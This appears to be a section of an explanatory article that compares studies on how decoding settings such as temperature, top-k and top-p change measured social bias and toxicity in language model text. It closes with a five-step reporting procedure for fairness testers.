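The default also depends on the software. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for a version 5 release candidate, the library uses greedy decoding unless the user turns sampling on. Sampling then uses k = 50, t = 1 and p = 1 unless the model has its own settings. A k of 50 is near the bottom of the range in the 2022 study, and at that end negative rates tended to be lower and gaps wider.

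## Whether other studies agree, and what a fairness test should report

Other researchers agree that decoding settings change fairness scores but disagree about the direction. Freer sampling (a higher temperature, k or p) raised negative rates in the 2022 study by Dhamala and colleagues. Another study from the same year found that it mostly lowered them, and later work found that it raised them in some models and lowered them in others given identical tasks. A tester therefore can't assume that either a low or a high setting is safer for a particular model.

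### Early signs that the setting matters

Sheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern in 2021 as Dhamala and colleagues did a year later, although they compared only one setting of top-k with one of top-p. For GPT-2, the shares of texts with negative regard were:

| Groups | Top-k | Top-p | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and straight people | 53% and 18% | 53% and 31% | 35 → 22 |
| Men and women | 31% and 21% | 36% and 30% | 10 → 6 |
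| Black and white people | 35% and 24% | 46% and 36% | 11 → 10 |

All three gaps narrowed because results worsened more for the better-treated group. Sheng and colleagues also tested GPT and XLNet. Across the three models and six groups, the negative rate was higher with top-p in 16 of 18 cases, and seven of the nine gaps were smaller. The only rate that fell was XLNet's for gay people, from 50% to 43%.

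Another measure used by Sheng and colleagues gave the opposite result. It compares the sentiment of texts whose prompts differ in a single detail, such as a country or a name, and a lower score is fairer. GPT-2 scored 0.36 with top-p, 0.32 with top-k and 0.19 with greedy decoding or beam search. But they generated only one text per prompt for this measure. Two texts about the same group would also differ by chance, and more so under freer sampling, so part of the score is due to randomness. They noted that diversity can be a confounding factor.

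Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 that temperature can change which gender a model appears to be biased against. They divided the average toxicity of GPT-2's texts about women by that of its texts about men, using prompts from BOLD. When the model added ten tokens to each prompt, the texts about men were more toxic at t = 0.6, but not at t = 1. Length mattered too: with the software's default settings, the ratio was 1.07 for ten new tokens and 1.43 for 50. (They also report an effect of "top-k", but they mean the number of partial texts that beam search keeps, so this isn't evidence about top-k sampling.)

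A ratio can exaggerate such changes. GPT-2's texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as those about Hinduism at 10 tokens and 3.8 times as toxic at 40. The first ratio may be that high only because the toxicity rate for Hinduism was close to zero, and a reader can't tell without seeing both rates.

The choice of scoring tool could matter even more than the decoding setting. For GPT-3's texts on the BOLD prompts, at a temperature of 1 and a length of ten tokens, the women-to-men toxicity ratio was 1.83 according to Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and 0.85 according to Perspective API, a similar tool from Jigsaw. When the temperature and length changed, Detoxify's ratio stayed between 1.60 and 1.83 and Perspective API's between 0.83 and 0.85, so Detoxify always found more toxicity for women and Perspective API always found more for men. On a set of simpler templates, both tools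 found more toxicity for women, and the setting made a bigger difference. At 30 tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised Detoxify's ratio from 1.31 to 1.88. These figures come from only five texts per prompt.

### The opposite result

Das and Balke (2022) found in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation* that toxicity and negative sentiment mostly fell as the temperature rose. This is the most direct challenge to the findings of Dhamala et al.

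Their six models were GPT-2 Large, two sizes of GPT-Neo and three sizes of GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie and Davinci). They used ten sentence openings about respect and ten about work, modeled on those of Sheng and colleagues, for Black people and for white people. For each opening and setting, they generated 150 texts of 50 tokens. They scored sentiment with VADER and toxicity with their own classifier. The classifier was 98% accurate overall, but only 58% of the test comments it labeled "toxic" really had that label.

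Unlike Dhamala and colleagues, Das and Balke combined decoding algorithms. They varied the temperature from 0.2 to 0.9 while holding p at 0.3 or 0.9, or k at 10, 50 or 90. They also varied p from 0.2 to 0.9 and k from 10 to 110, each at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9. GPT-3's interface didn't offer top-k, so the top-k results cover only the other three models.

They summarized each series with Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if the score goes up with every increase in the setting and −1 if it always goes down. Of the 168 coefficients their tables list for temperature, 159 are negative. There are a few clear exceptions. On the openings about respect for Black people, GPT-2 Large became more toxic with temperature when p was 0.3 (a correlation of 0.83), and Curie did so when p was 0.9 (0.87). The other five models became less toxic with temperature at each of those settings.

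Das and Balke's results for top-p depend on the temperature. At t = 0.9, 44 of the 48 coefficients are negative, so a higher p usually went with less toxic or less negative text. At t = 0.3, 29 of the 48 are positive, as are nine of the eleven with a p-value below 0.05. Das and Balke concluded that there was no relation at this temperature, but the coefficients lean towards the results of Dhamala and colleagues. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because Dhamala and colleagues varied p on its own, presumably at t = 1, which is much closer to 0.9, where the two studies disagree.

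Changing k had no consistent effect. Only five of 48 coefficients had a p-value below 0.05, two positive and three negative. One possible reason is that k went only up to 110, whereas Dhamala and colleagues went up to 2,000.

Das and Balke's tables contain errors, so the consistent signs of the correlations are better evidence than the reported significance. With eight settings, a correlation of 0.97 is highly significant, but the tables list a p-value of 0.30 for it and 0.03 for a correlation of −0.01. For temperature at k = 50, the sentiment results for two different sets of openings also have the same three coefficients, which suggests a copying mistake.

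The two studies also disagree about quality. Das and Balke had crowdworkers rate text from GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-Neo, and fluency fell as sampling became freer, so a user of these models would have to trade fluency against toxicity. In the 2022 study by Dhamala and colleagues, lower temperatures tended to produce text that was both rated higher and less negative. As a compromise, Das and Balke suggest a p of 0.6 to 0.7, and a temperature of 0.7 with top-p or 0.5 to 0.6 with top-k. These values are rough because crowdworkers rated only ten texts per setting.

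The studies don't conflict over the gap between groups. Das and Balke reported much higher scores for Black people than for white people, but they didn't analyze how the difference changed with the decoding setting.

### Why the results might conflict

Das and Balke attribute their result to dilution. A higher temperature makes neutral words more likely, so the model picks biased ones less often. This explanation works when the biased words are the most probable ones, but not when they are only plausible alternatives, as they may have been in the study by Dhamala and colleagues. Both studies used models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families and similar openings, though, so it isn't obvious why biased words would rank so differently in the two.

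Text length may also explain why the results differ. Dhamala and colleagues scored only the first sentence, while Das and Balke scored 50 tokens. Over 50 tokens, a model may repeat the same insult at a low temperature, and it may start writing about other people at any temperature.

The measures also differ. "The man worked as a drug dealer" expresses negative regard but contains no insult or threat, so a toxicity classifier may not flag it. Both teams measured sentiment with VADER, so this difference can't explain their disagreement over sentiment, but they used different cut-offs for counting a text as negative. The choice of groups is a weaker explanation, because both studies included Black and white people, and Das and Balke found the downward trend for both groups.

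None of the studies discussed here tests these explanations. A simple start would be to score the same set of texts for both regard and toxicity, once on the first sentence alone and once on the whole text. That would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of length.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Differences in measurement are unlikely to be the whole story, because the direction can vary between models within one study. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, gave four models 343 programming tasks, such as writing a function that decides whether a person is suitable as a journalist. They ran each program on imaginary people who differed in only one attribute, such as gender or religion, and counted the program as biased if the results differed. With five programs per task at each temperature, the shares of biased programs were:

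| Model | t = 0.2 | t = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 60.6% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| codechat-bison | 19.4% | 40.1% |

Raising the temperature more than halved the rate for CodeLlama but doubled it for codechat-bison, a Google model. Claude 3 Haiku did worst at an intermediate temperature, with a rate of 44.4% at t = 0.8. More than 95% of the programs ran at every setting, so broken code doesn't explain the differences. All four models were old by 2026, but the comparison is still the best evidence that a result for one model may not apply to another.

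Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, found a smaller effect in newer models. They checked whether programs for hiring, college admission and medical treatment gave people extra points for attributes like race or income. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the share of biased programs fell from about 0.51 to 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 for Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. Llama's code quality also fell, from about 0.71 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the apparent gain in fairness may come from worse code, because a program without a recognizable scoring rule counts as unbiased.

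Freer sampling made models favor stereotypes more often in a test about Nepali society. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, how strongly they agreed with a stereotype and with a sentence that contradicted it. Across 405 sentence pairs, the share in which the stereotype scored higher rose from 0.364 at p = 0.3 to 0.414 at p = 0.85 and above, or about 20 more pairs for an average model. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share by a similar amount, from 0.36 to 0.43.

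Pandey and Chhetri also had the models complete the first six words of each stereotype, and about 74% to 75% of the completions were stereotypical at every setting. This stability is hard to interpret because the numbers don't fit the stated method. A completion was supposed to count as stereotypical only if its similarity to the original stereotype exceeded 0.7. If 74% of completions had passed that threshold, the average similarity would be at least 0.52, but the reported average is about 0.22.

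A model can also be biased by making the members of one group sound more alike than those of another. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 short stories about each of 60 computer-generated faces at every setting. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at all five temperatures and all five values of p. Stories about Black people were more alike than those about white people at every setting except t = 2, the highest temperature tested, where the order reversed. The racial difference was small, as little as 0.05 standard deviations at lower temperatures and 0.06 in the other direction at t = 2. It also had no simple relation to randomness, since it shrank as the temperature rose but was largest at p = 0.8 when Lee varied p instead.

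In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that temperature can also influence fairness when models make decisions rather than write descriptions. They had 16 models sentence defendants in cases based on Chinese court documents. More inconsistent sentencing was associated with less systematic bias, so a model can show a small gap between groups and still treat individuals erratically.

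These studies used different tasks and definitions of bias, and none of them repeats the 2022 experiment on a newer model.

### A procedure for testers

Dhamala and colleagues recommended that fairness evaluations report decoding details in a standard way, and that developers tune decoding for fairness as well as for quality and diversity. Together with the later evidence, this suggests five steps:

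1. Fix the intended use, and write prompts that resemble it. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on men and women described as Christian or Muslim. When the task was to continue a story, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of texts for all four groups. When it was to write a human-resources memo, no group exceeded 5%. Someone who tested only one type of prompt could either flag the model for every group or pass it completely.

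2. Test the setting that users will get, and several others around it, including different text lengths. Das and Balke show why one setting per algorithm is not enough: at t = 0.9, GPT-2 was more toxic with k = 70 than with p = 0.6, but less toxic with k = 50 than with p = 0.6. Testing every combination would take too long, so Akyürek and colleagues advise choosing a plausible and representative selection for the application.

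3. Report each group's negative rate as well as the gaps, with a margin of error for both. The figures from Sheng and colleagues illustrate the need for rates: the gap between gay and straight people shrank by 13 points without any improvement for gay people. Vladimirova and colleagues call for uncertainty intervals, the number of samples per prompt and the policy on random seeds, which determine the random choices made during sampling.

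4. Use more than one scoring tool, and have people check a sample of the texts. This follows from the opposite verdicts that Akyürek and colleagues got from two toxicity tools. They propose a table with one row for each combination of prompts and decoding settings and one column for each tool, plus a column for human ratings.

5. Publish every setting, including those left at their defaults. Sheng and colleagues asked for this in 2021. The list should include the exact model version, temperature, k, p, maximum length, and the scoring tools with their cut-offs. Vladimirova and colleagues add refusals, because a model may decline requests about some groups more often than others, and an audit that discards refusals will miss this.

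For the margin of error, a tester can compare two settings opening by opening. Let g_i be the gap between two groups for opening i, keeping the plus or minus sign, and let d_i be the change in g_i from one setting to the other. With n openings, an approximate 95% interval for the average change is:

$$\bar{d} \pm t^{*}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the changes, and t* is a constant from the t-distribution (2.26 for ten openings and 1.98 for 100). If s_d were 15 percentage points, an invented figure, the margin would be 10.7 points with ten openings and 3.0 points with 100. If a gap narrowed by six points, as GPT-2's gap between men and women did in the 2022 study, the result would be inconclusive with ten openings and clear with 100.

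Keeping the sign of a gap matters because chance inflates absolute gaps. If two groups have the same true rate and the standard error of their difference is 2 points, the absolute gap will still average about 1.6 points. Settings with noisier results would therefore look less fair even if the groups' true rates were equal.

The provider's controls determine how much of this a tester can do on a commercial model. When Lee ran the GPT-4o mini experiment, OpenAI's programming interface accepted temperatures from 0 to 2 and values of p from 0 to 1, and OpenAI advised users to change one or the other but not both. Pandey and Chhetri set both parameters through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. The available controls can differ between models and change over time, so the tester should check the current documentation for the exact version being tested. If the provider fixes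 the sampling settings, the tester can still measure rates and gaps for the product as it is, but not how much they depend on decoding.
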